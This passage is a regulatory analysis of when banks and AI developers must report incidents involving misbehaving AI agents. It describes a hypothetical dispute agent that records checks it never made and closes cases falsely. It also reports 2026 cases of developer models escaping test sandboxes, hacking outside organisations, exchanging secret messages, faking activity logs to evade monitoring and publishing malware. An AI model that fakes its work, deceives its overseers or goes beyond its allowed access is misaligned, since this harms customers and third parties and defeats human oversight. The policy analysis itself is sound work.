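Near-miss reporting has a longer history in banking and aviation. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the Basel II banking rules, which treat near-miss data as an input to managing operational risk, and international aviation rules that require investigation of near misses without assigning blame. Gupta and colleagues suggest borrowing another aviation practice, in which experts periodically observe routine flights and record departures from procedure. A financial regulator could similarly require reports when an algorithm's output comes close to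 breaching a trading limit. Gupta and colleagues credit aviation's reporting system with contributing to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades, although better aircraft and training presumably contributed too.

### US model-risk guidance without agents

Supervisors can also learn about a failing model without an incident report. Banks test their models before using them, monitor them afterwards and have independent staff challenge the results, a discipline known as model risk management. US supervisors publish guidance on this, and their examiners can ask to see the records. An examiner might learn from them that a credit model has deteriorated, even if the bank never considered this an incident.

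Hsu and colleagues report that SR 26-2, the guidance the federal banking agencies issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. The exclusion doesn't repeal any duty to report, because model-risk guidance covers how banks manage their models. Supervisors also keep their general powers over unsafe practices, so banks still can't run agents carelessly. But banks and examiners lose a common standard for judging an agent's conduct. As a result, a statistical model that predicts loan defaults may get closer supervision than the agent that acts on its predictions.

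Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion has worsened an existing problem. Regulators lack a shared vocabulary for discussing agents with banks, and can do little to compare deployments or find outliers. This affects reporting because a bank can recognise a departure from intended behaviour only if somebody has written down what the agent should do. If one bank records such departures as control failures and another records them as quality issues, their supervisor will struggle to notice that both banks have the same problem.

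The solution Hsu and colleagues propose is an Agent Reliability Profile, a testable statement of how independently an agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. The statement no longer holds if the agent crosses one of those boundaries. A bank cannot issue the profile if the agent fails a critical safety measure, even if its average performance is high, so an agent could not make up for invented checks by closing cases quickly. Hsu and colleagues designed the profile as evidence of reliability, not as a reporting trigger, but a supervisor could ask banks to report serious boundary crossings, and every bank would then have a written boundary to check. The profile is still a draft proposal from the people developing it, and they offer no evidence yet that banks would describe similar agents in the same way.

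### Proposals for earlier triggers

Reformers want AI incidents to be reportable earlier, or on grounds that fit AI better. Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding when to escalate an AI incident internationally, and tried them on ten cases. Some events would require escalation before anyone had confirmed harm: a model's assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control over a model. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization, to which countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

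They would reserve this treatment for risks where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Few failures in banking meet all three conditions. A bank that discovers its model invented dispute checks can usually reopen the cases and pay its customers. The last condition is the most relevant to finance, because one bank cannot see whether its model is doing the same thing at twenty others.

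Gomez and colleagues have a separate test for near misses, which applies when the near miss has revealed a fault that could affect other systems or countries. An event that passes this test leads to an alert, a lower-level response meant for sharing information or offering help. In their trial, a case of "strategic misalignment" by an autonomous agent led to an alert. Of the other nine cases, five led to escalation, one to an alert and three to no action.

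Gomez and colleagues' proposal for continuing harms is more useful for goal drift, which has no obvious beginning or end. Financial firms already monitor fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The proposal would apply this method to AI, with an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm as the trigger. A bank could track the share of its arrears agent's repayment plans that customers break, and report when it exceeds the tolerance. The baseline would have to stay at the level the bank approved, because a slow enough drift would always look normal against a baseline updated every month.

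Gupta and colleagues propose an international database to which regulators would submit AI-driven trades that move a price by more than 5% or push volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average. The submissions would omit dates and times to protect firms' trading strategies. These triggers are easy to measure, but they would miss an agent that deceives its firm without moving the market.

### Objections and replies

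The most practical objection is that supervisors would receive too many reports. If a bank runs 300 agents and its access controls block ten improper requests from each agent a month, it has 3,000 near misses a month, nearly all of them harmless. The US bank regulators dropped policy violations from their incident definition for a similar reason. The trial by Gomez and colleagues does not resolve this objection. They chose ten notable cases, so they could not measure how many trivial events their criteria would catch.

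Regulation SCI offers a better answer, since it separates urgent notices from records and quarterly summaries. The bank could report a serious deception immediately and give its supervisor a quarterly count of blocked requests by type. This would take much less work than filing 3,000 reports, and the supervisor could still notice if the same type of request suddenly became common at several banks.

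Critics can also object that terms such as "deception" and "loss of control" are too vague for a legal duty. A firm might not know whether an agent's false statement is a deception or a hallucination. Gomez and colleagues raise a similar concern about the EU AI Act, whose triggers they say developers cannot practically test. They also criticise California's SB 53 for setting numerical thresholds so high that they miss moderate but real harm. They prefer DORA's approach, which sets measurable thresholds for several kinds of impact.

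A reporting trigger based on observable conduct would avoid much of the vagueness. Regulators could, for instance, require a report when an agent records a required check it didn't make, uses a credential nobody assigned to it, or continues after an authorised person has told it to stop. A bank could test for each of these in its logs without determining what the agent intended. The trigger would still need a minimum scale, because otherwise a single false record would have to be reported.

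Firms also complain of overlapping regimes, as SIFMA and its allies did when they asked the SEC to rescind its cyber disclosure item. A new AI form would give a bank another report to file during a crisis. Regulators can instead take AI reports through existing channels. Korea's guidelines use the one for financial incidents. Schwab and colleagues describe how Israel's anti-money-laundering authority also kept its existing channel, but told firms to file when a suspicion arises through generative AI or deepfakes. The authority can still retrieve the AI cases separately.

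This approach requires changing the trigger. Schwab and colleagues warn that a borrowed channel keeps the trigger of its original regime, so an AI incident with no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction may not create a duty to report. Gomez and colleagues make much the same point, but the two papers share two authors, so this is not independent confirmation. The incident definitions in DORA and the US bank rule support the warning more directly, because a bank can mislead thousands of customers without clearly meeting either definition.

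Fear of liability is harder to answer. A firm that reports its agent's deception may give its regulator evidence of poor controls, and customers' lawyers may later obtain the report. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, firms regulated by the FCA don't want to alarm the regulator over something that turns out to be nothing, but they risk sanctions if they fail to report something they should have. The FINRA rule is especially uncomfortable because it requires a firm to report its own conclusion that it broke the law.

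India's proposals would separate disclosure from punishment. Besides the FREE-AI recommendation, Schwab and colleagues describe plans for a national AI incident database where reporting would carry no threat of penalty. Aviation reporting schemes offer similar protection, except in cases of gross negligence. This protection is easiest to justify for near misses, where no customer has a loss to recover. Extending it to incidents that cause harm would be much more contentious, because a bank could release an agent carelessly, report the damage promptly and expect lenient treatment.

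Removing penalties entirely would also weaken a mandatory duty. Of the 27 AI reporting provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. A bank that faces legal risk only if it reports has an incentive to stay silent. The strongest approach is probably to protect firms that report near misses promptly and penalise those that conceal actual harm.

The quality of reports matters as well as their number. Schwab and colleagues note that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommend mandatory formats for AI incident reports. Under the UK's current arrangement, one bank could write that its agent "closed cases prematurely" and another that its agent "fabricated evidence of review", and the supervisor might not realise that both meant the same behaviour.

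### The dispute agent's other reporting routes

Regulation SCI doesn't cover the dispute agent, because its bank is not an exchange or another market institution that the regulation binds. The agent places no orders, so the MiFID II duties on algorithmic trading don't apply. FINRA's rule would apply only if a US broker ran the agent. In that case, 14,000 customers and 18 days of false records would easily be enough to require a report, provided that the closures violated a financial rule or standard of conduct.

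The bank might reasonably decide that the agent's behaviour falls below the UK's incident thresholds, but the FCA's general duties still apply, and the bank would find it hard to argue that the FCA would not expect to hear about it. The agent invented checks for over two weeks, no control stopped it, and an analyst noticed only because some closed cases looked odd. On any ordinary reading, that is a significant failure of systems or controls. The false notes are also irregularities in the bank's records, and their number and the control weakness they expose suggest that they are significant.

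The 2026 figures are less helpful. The agent affected 8.75% of the service's customers, far below 40%. Redress would reach £10 million only if the bank owed affected customers more than about £714 each on average. But the bank should check for large disputes, because two customers each standing to lose more than £10,000 would be enough. It should also consider SUP 15.3.1R if any customer faced serious hardship while waiting for a refund.

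The safest course is for the bank to call its FCA supervisor on 19 April, as soon as it has reason to believe that there are more than a handful of false closures, and to follow up in writing because the matter is complex. It doesn't need to know how many customers were affected or why the agent made the false closures before it calls. If the bank later found that the harm had passed a threshold, it would still need to file an incident report.

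If the agent had accurately marked the cases "closed without review", the argument for notifying the FCA would be only slightly weaker. The bank's records would contain no irregularity, but its controls would still have failed and its customers would still be waiting. The argument would be much weaker if a reviewer had caught every false note before it entered a case file, because the bank could then say that its controls had worked. But if the bank planned to remove that reviewer the following month, it would still have good reason to tell the FCA what the agent had tried to do.

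## What the AI laws require, and from whom

The duties described so far apply to a financial firm whatever software it runs. Legislators in the EU, California, New York and Illinois have also written reporting rules specifically for AI, and some of these rules describe misaligned behaviour much more closely than anything in DORA does. But most of these duties fall on the company that builds the model or system, and most apply only when the harm is grave.

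| Provision | Who must report | Trigger | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident that the deployer has identified | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
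| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | Critical safety incident, as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

### The EU's "serious incident"

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is a serious incident if it causes, even indirectly, one of four harms:

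- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The first half of this definition is very broad. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a malfunction as any function of the system "not performing as intended", and its examples include downtime, drops in accuracy and "unexpected system behaviour". A loan agent that fakes affordability checks is malfunctioning in this sense even while it runs normally. Nobody has to show that the bank's security failed or that its data lost one of the four properties.

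The list of harms then excludes most of what such an agent is likely to do. In the Commission's draft, harm to property is serious when damage leaves the property unusable for its purpose. This test suits physical damage, such as a flooded warehouse, better than financial harm, such as a loan the borrower can't afford. A disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible to count. Corrupted records of financial transactions could qualify, but only if nobody could reliably restore them.

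For financial firms, the harm to fundamental rights matters most. The European Commission counts only infringements that significantly interfere with EU Charter rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods or have names from a certain region. Suppose a bank rewards an AI loan agent for low default rates, and the agent learns to reject applicants from three districts where many migrants live. DORA's general definition probably doesn't cover this behaviour, because every record is accurate and the service works, but it would be a serious incident under the AI Act.

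The link between the malfunction and the harm can be indirect. In the Commission's draft example, a lender refuses someone a loan because a system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. The example illustrates only causation, since one refused loan would not be a large-scale infringement. The draft excludes harm that results from users' own errors or from wrong and unexpected uses. A loan officer who approves a bad application because the agent falsely reported a clean check has made no such error, so the agent's deception would still count as an indirect cause of the harm.

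### When a bank is a provider

Articles 73 and 26(5) apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which in finance include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. The list excludes systems that detect financial fraud and doesn't mention customer service, payment disputes or trading. Most of a bank's AI agents are therefore outside both articles, regardless of how they behave.

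For a high-risk system, the bank's duty depends on its role. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that a provider is a company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that buys a finished credit-scoring product is a deployer. But a bank that builds its own loan agent on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic is the provider of that agent, while that company remains the provider of the model. Many banks will probably be providers without thinking of themselves as AI developers.

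A provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred, once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft counts software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the alterations to consider. A bank that rushed out a new prompt to limit the damage on the day it discovered the incident could breach this rule.

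A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead. A bank that only uses a high-risk system must therefore still report serious incidents. If the bank uses the system to provide its financial services, the authority is normally its financial supervisor.

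### The reduced duty for firms under other reporting laws

If the provider of an Annex III system is already subject to an EU law with equivalent reporting obligations, Article 73(9) requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft gives NIS2 as an example of an equivalent law, and incidents other than fundamental rights infringements should be reported under the sector's own rules. DORA is the natural equivalent for a bank, since it replaces NIS2 for financial firms.

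This reduction depends on who the provider is. A bank that builds its own loan agent qualifies because it is subject to DORA. A software company that sells the same agent to banks is not normally subject to DORA's duty to report major incidents, so it would still have to file full reports under Article 73.

The arrangement leaves no gap in either of two cases involving a bank's own loan agent. If the agent corrupts the loan ledger beyond repair, the harm to infrastructure is no longer reportable under the AI Act, but it is reportable under DORA. If the agent rejects applicants from certain neighbourhoods, that is still reportable under the AI Act.

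Now suppose the agent assesses what borrowers in arrears can afford, and starts to set repayments far above what they can pay, while recording every figure correctly. After months of severe stress, one borrower ends up in hospital. The AI Act's list of serious incidents includes serious harm to health, even when the link is indirect, but Article 73(9) removes this harm from what the bank must report. DORA has no criterion for harm to health, and without false records or a compromise of security, the bank may not have an ICT-related incident. The bank could then have no duty to report the incident under either law.

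A lawyer could try to close the gap by arguing that DORA is not "equivalent" for harms it doesn't cover. That reading fits the provision's purpose of avoiding duplicate reports, since there can be no duplicate if the other law requires no report. But the wording supports the opposite reading, because it refers to laws that bind the provider, not to whether an event is reportable under them. The Commission could settle the matter in its final guidance by limiting the reduction to incidents that the other law covers.

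The gap is small because it affects only high-risk systems that financial firms provide themselves, and only misbehaviour that causes a grave harm without damaging data or services. Far more misaligned behaviour falls outside Article 73 because the system isn't high-risk. A chat agent that misleads 10,000 savers, for example, would not be covered even without Article 73(9).

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

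The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for Annex III systems, such as those used for credit scoring, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The obligations for AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates begin on 2 August 2028.

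The duty to report in Article 73 seems to have been postponed too, though this is less clear. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it has no systems to apply to until Article 6, which defines those systems, takes effect. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus postponed Article 6 together with the requirements for high-risk systems. Both are in Chapter III of the Act, whereas Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which covers monitoring after a system reaches the market. A cautious provider could still conclude from this placement that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026.

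The Omnibus is better read as postponing Article 73 in effect, even though it did not change the article's starting date. It would be strange if a provider had to report a system's failures before it had to test the system, document it or keep its logs. The same reasoning applies to the deployer's duty, which is in Chapter III.

The delay may last much longer for some systems. Orrick notes that a system on the EU market before the new date is subject to the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A bank that launched a loan agent in November 2027 and left it largely unchanged might never have to file an Article 73 report about it.

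The guidance is also a draft. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on it until 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. Some of the draft's examples are still placeholders, and firms should treat the draft as provisional, especially its narrow reading of fundamental rights.

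### General-purpose models

Article 55 creates a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most powerful models. These providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under the AI Office's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

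This duty already applies, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code separates cybersecurity breaches from serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, and sets a different reporting deadline for each. The separate category helps when a model breaks into someone else's computers, because the damage may be hard to describe as harm to property.

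TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Article 55's duties apply once a provider has placed a model on the market. Developers find much of the worst behaviour earlier, during training and testing. A bank that rents a model has no duty under Article 55, although the provider may need the bank's logs to write its own report.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

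SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A bank that adapts a rented model for its own use comes nowhere near that figure. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
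- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. The provision on deception does not require actual harm, so it is the closest any of these laws comes to a duty to report misaligned behaviour as such.

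It applies only if the model deceived the developer, so lying to a customer or a bank isn't enough. The deception must have served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and must have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers routinely test whether a model will deceive them, and without this exclusion every test that elicited such deception would be a reportable incident.

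The final condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, a catastrophic risk is one of over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The enacted definition also counts serious injuries, and requires the harm to come from a single incident in which a model does one of a few things, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

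The law gives no baseline for "increased". A developer could compare the event with its own previous assessment of the model. A deception it had already predicted would then demonstrate no increase in risk, so a developer that predicted more deception would have less to report. Or it could compare the danger with what it would have been if the model had behaved as intended. Almost any successful deception by a very capable model would then count as an increase, and whether it was reportable would depend almost entirely on the word "materially".

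A report can be short. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database that reproduces the law's reporting provisions, it includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can use the same mechanism, so a bank could volunteer a report about its supplier's model. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but does not have to review anyone else's. Developers' reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

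### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to covering misaligned behaviour. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's definition, so a developer that has no duty to report in California will usually have none in New York.

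According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its reporting duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large bank earns more than that, but the duty would apply to it only if it also developed a frontier model. The office that receives the reports is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks in New York. Its officials could in principle connect a developer's report with trouble at a bank, though no bank has to file anything to help them.

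Illinois SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also applies to large frontier developers. Its main addition is a requirement for annual independent audits of these developers beginning in 2028, the first in any state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might find a deception that the developer had missed or had decided not to report.

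### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills when the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", so this is a rare case in which a developer itself calls its models' behaviour misaligned.

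OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent getting forbidden internet access and exchanging messages with other agents. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day and handled it as an outage. They repaired the service and let the tests resume because the people in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing.

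Nobody died or was injured, so under SB 53 only the provision on deception could apply. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites an investigation by the AI research organisation METR in reporting that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The agents seem to have deceived the developer to defeat its monitoring.

California's AI law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, reporting that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI told the models to attack the targets in the test and did not ask them to hide from OpenAI, even if, as a developer might argue, a hacking test naturally invites a model to get around obstacles,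 including the test's own limits.

California's officials nevertheless concluded that no report was due. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The best defence of that conclusion is the catastrophic-risk condition, because stealing the answers to a test is far less serious than causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were becoming capable enough that real loss of control could occur. If an event its own developer describes this way does not demonstrate increased risk, very few events that cause no harm will do so.

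The AI Act gives a more uncertain answer. Article 73 doesn't apply because the models were not part of a high-risk system. Under Article 55, OpenAI could argue that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. That argument doesn't cover the whole event, because OpenAI's account also says that a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by then, OpenAI would need another reason not to report that model's part in the event.

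*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the event was reportable under the Act but that future events may not be. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, amid doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November. The Commission has not announced a conclusion.

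In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI called this misalignment too, and filed an incident report with the Commission. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, and neither it nor OpenAI has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. TNW notes that nothing was stolen and that nobody has shown measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the agents' activity, and a duty to report is of little use when the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

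### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration.

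The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

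Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That is reasonable for the research model, which did what its task required until it understood the situation, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had enough information to stop. Anthropic itself says the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior". The classification makes no difference to the company whose data the model took, but it would matter under a rule that applied to misaligned behaviour.

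SB 53 fits these cases even less well than it fits OpenAI's. Anthropic reports no injuries and doesn't describe Claude deceiving the company to escape its controls. Mythos 5's malicious software deceived outsiders, but SB 53's deception provision doesn't protect them. The provision's first condition is therefore not met, so its exclusion for evaluations doesn't matter. Article 55 fits better, at least for models Anthropic had already released, because the Code of Practice has a category for cybersecurity breaches.

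The public record shows only part of what the companies told the authorities:

| Recipient | OpenAI, about Hugging Face | Anthropic, about its three cases | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Briefed before the public announcement | Briefed before the public announcement | Not public |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Not public; an official said no report was due | Not public | Not public |
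| Law enforcement | Contacted | Not public | Reported |
| Affected organisations | Notified Hugging Face | Notified its test partner and contacted the three organisations, reaching two by 30 July | Said it would contact affected parties as required |

Commission officials confirmed the briefings to reporters, according to Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They said the companies had informed them "bilaterally" and that the Commission might follow up more formally. It is not public whether either company also filed a formal Article 55 report about these events. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and "other government authorities", without naming them.

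Companies have voluntarily disclosed a good deal of detail, but on their own terms. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators of the OpenAI event agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were, and that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. A supervisor who received a formal report would probably ask first about the safeguards and the activity in May.

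### The victim's side

Hugging Face faced none of this uncertainty. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion into its production systems, with unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company replaced the credentials, hired forensic specialists, checked whether customers' data was affected and reported the matter to law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model was involved or whose it was, and OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July.

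A bank in Hugging Face's position would also have an ordinary breach. An outside party would have entered its systems and read its data, which meets the incident definitions in DORA, the US bank rule and the GDPR far more clearly than anything its own agent is likely to do. The bank would see an attacker stealing credentials and couldn't know that a developer was running a test, so it would have good reason to treat the access as malicious under DORA. It wouldn't have to mention misalignment in its report, and it probably wouldn't know enough to do so.

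The party with the clearest duty to report therefore knows the least about the cause. If supervisors had heard only from Hugging Face, they would have learned about a skilled intruder but not about how OpenAI's models behaved when they could not complete a task. OpenAI has that information, but whether it must share it depends on disputed readings of Article 55 and SB 53.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, and the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. A bank in that situation would have had nothing to report until the developer contacted it. The bank's contract with a developer might require the developer to notify it of such events, but the organisations in Anthropic's cases were not necessarily customers. One was a security company whose scanner happened to install the malicious software.

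### The dispute agent under the AI laws

The bank has no reporting duty under any of these laws. Handling payment disputes is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so it doesn't matter whether the bank is the agent's provider or its deployer. The events of April 2027 would also come before the new starting date of 2 December 2027.

Even if the agent were high-risk, its behaviour would probably not count as a serious incident. The bank can reopen the cases and correct the files, so the damage is reversible. The Commission counts interference with Charter rights only if it is significant and on a large scale. Delayed refunds for some of 14,000 people in one country would probably not meet that threshold, though a lawyer might argue that the missed refunds interfered with customers' property or their protection as consumers.

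The developer of the underlying model probably has no duty to report either. The agent's false notes deceived the bank, and California's provision covers only deception of the developer. The notes also fall far short of a catastrophic risk. Article 55 would require a report only if there were one of the grave harms in Article 3(49) or a cybersecurity breach, and there is neither.

The bank should probably still tell the developer what happened, because the model may tend to fake checks whenever a customer scores it on speed, and only the developer can look for that pattern across other banks. If the bank's reward alone produced the behaviour, the developer can do little about it. No AI law requires the bank to tell the developer, so whether the developer finds out depends on their contract and on the bank's willingness to admit what its agent did.

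## How long the firm has to report

The fixed time limits for a bank's first report range from four hours to 15 days. They start from different events, so a short limit can expire later than a long one.

| Regime | First report due | Starting event | Fixed deadlines for later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 4 hours, but no later than 24 hours from awareness | Classification as major | Intermediate: 72 hours after the first report. Final: one month after the latest intermediate report |
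| UK, general limit | As soon as practicable, with 24 hours expected | Determination that a threshold is met | Final, for banks and other "enhanced" firms: 30 working days after resolution, or 60 at most |
| UK, payment firms | 4 hours | First detection | As above |
| NIS2 | 24 hours | Awareness of a significant incident | Fuller notice: 72 hours after awareness. Final: one month after that notice |
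| GDPR | 72 hours, where feasible | Awareness of a breach | None |
| US bank rule | 36 hours | Determination that a notifiable incident has occurred | None |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | 4 business days | Determination that the incident is material | Amendment: 4 business days after missing details become known |
| New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determination that a cybersecurity incident has occurred | None |
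| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Awareness of a serious incident | None |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Immediately | Identification of a serious incident | None |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved | Final, under the Code: 60 days after resolution |
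| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Knowledge of facts that support a reasonable belief in an incident | None |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets DORA's time limits. In the UK, the binding rule requires only that firms report "as soon as is practicable", and the 24 hours are guidance. The FCA warns firms not to treat the 24 hours as time free to use up.

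### Pending changes in the US and the EU

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will add another US deadline. Covered firms will have to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom.

The duty has not started because CISA has not issued the final rule. It missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and then a September 2026 target reported in SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report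 incidents to CISA.

CISA's 2024 proposal would cover banks that already report under the US bank rule. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing ones. The two reporting periods will still start from different events. A bank may reasonably believe that something serious has happened days before it formally determines that it has, so its 72 hours to report to CISA could start well before its 36 hours to report to its banking regulator.

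In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, where firms would file reports under DORA, NIS2, the GDPR and some other laws. The proposal is part of a digital reform bill separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The bill would also extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require firms to notify the authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. The 72-hour deadline applies to banks until such a change takes effect. The bill allows 18 months after it enters into force to build the portal, so the portal would not be ready by April 2027.

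A shared portal would save a bank from entering the same facts several times, but each law would still have its own test of what to report. In the UK, a bank that must report to both the FCA and the PRA will file one form on the FCA's Connect platform.

### Five possible starting events

When a failure is hidden, the events that could start a deadline may be weeks apart. The dispute agent's incident occurred on 1 April, with the first false closure. The bank detected it at 09:00 on 19 April, when the analyst noticed something wrong. The bank became aware of it when someone knew enough to recognise an incident, possibly in the same minute or some hours later. The bank classifies the incident when it applies DORA's thresholds and finds it major. Under the US rules, the bank must also determine whether the effects are material, which might take days.

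Suppose a bank becomes aware of a data breach at 09:00 on Monday but does not decide that the incident is notifiable under the US bank rule until 09:00 on Saturday. The 72 hours under the GDPR run from when the bank became aware of the breach, so they end at 09:00 on Thursday. The 36 hours under the US rule run from the bank's decision, so they end at 21:00 on Sunday, three and a half days after the GDPR deadline.

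While drafting DORA's reporting time limits, EU officials changed the events they run from. In an earlier version, *Time limits for the initial notification and intermediate report and final reports* (2023), the 24 hours ran from when the firm detected the incident, and the 72 hours for the intermediate report ran from when it classified the incident. In the final text, the 24 hours run from when the firm becomes aware of the incident, and the 72 hours run from when it submits the initial notification.

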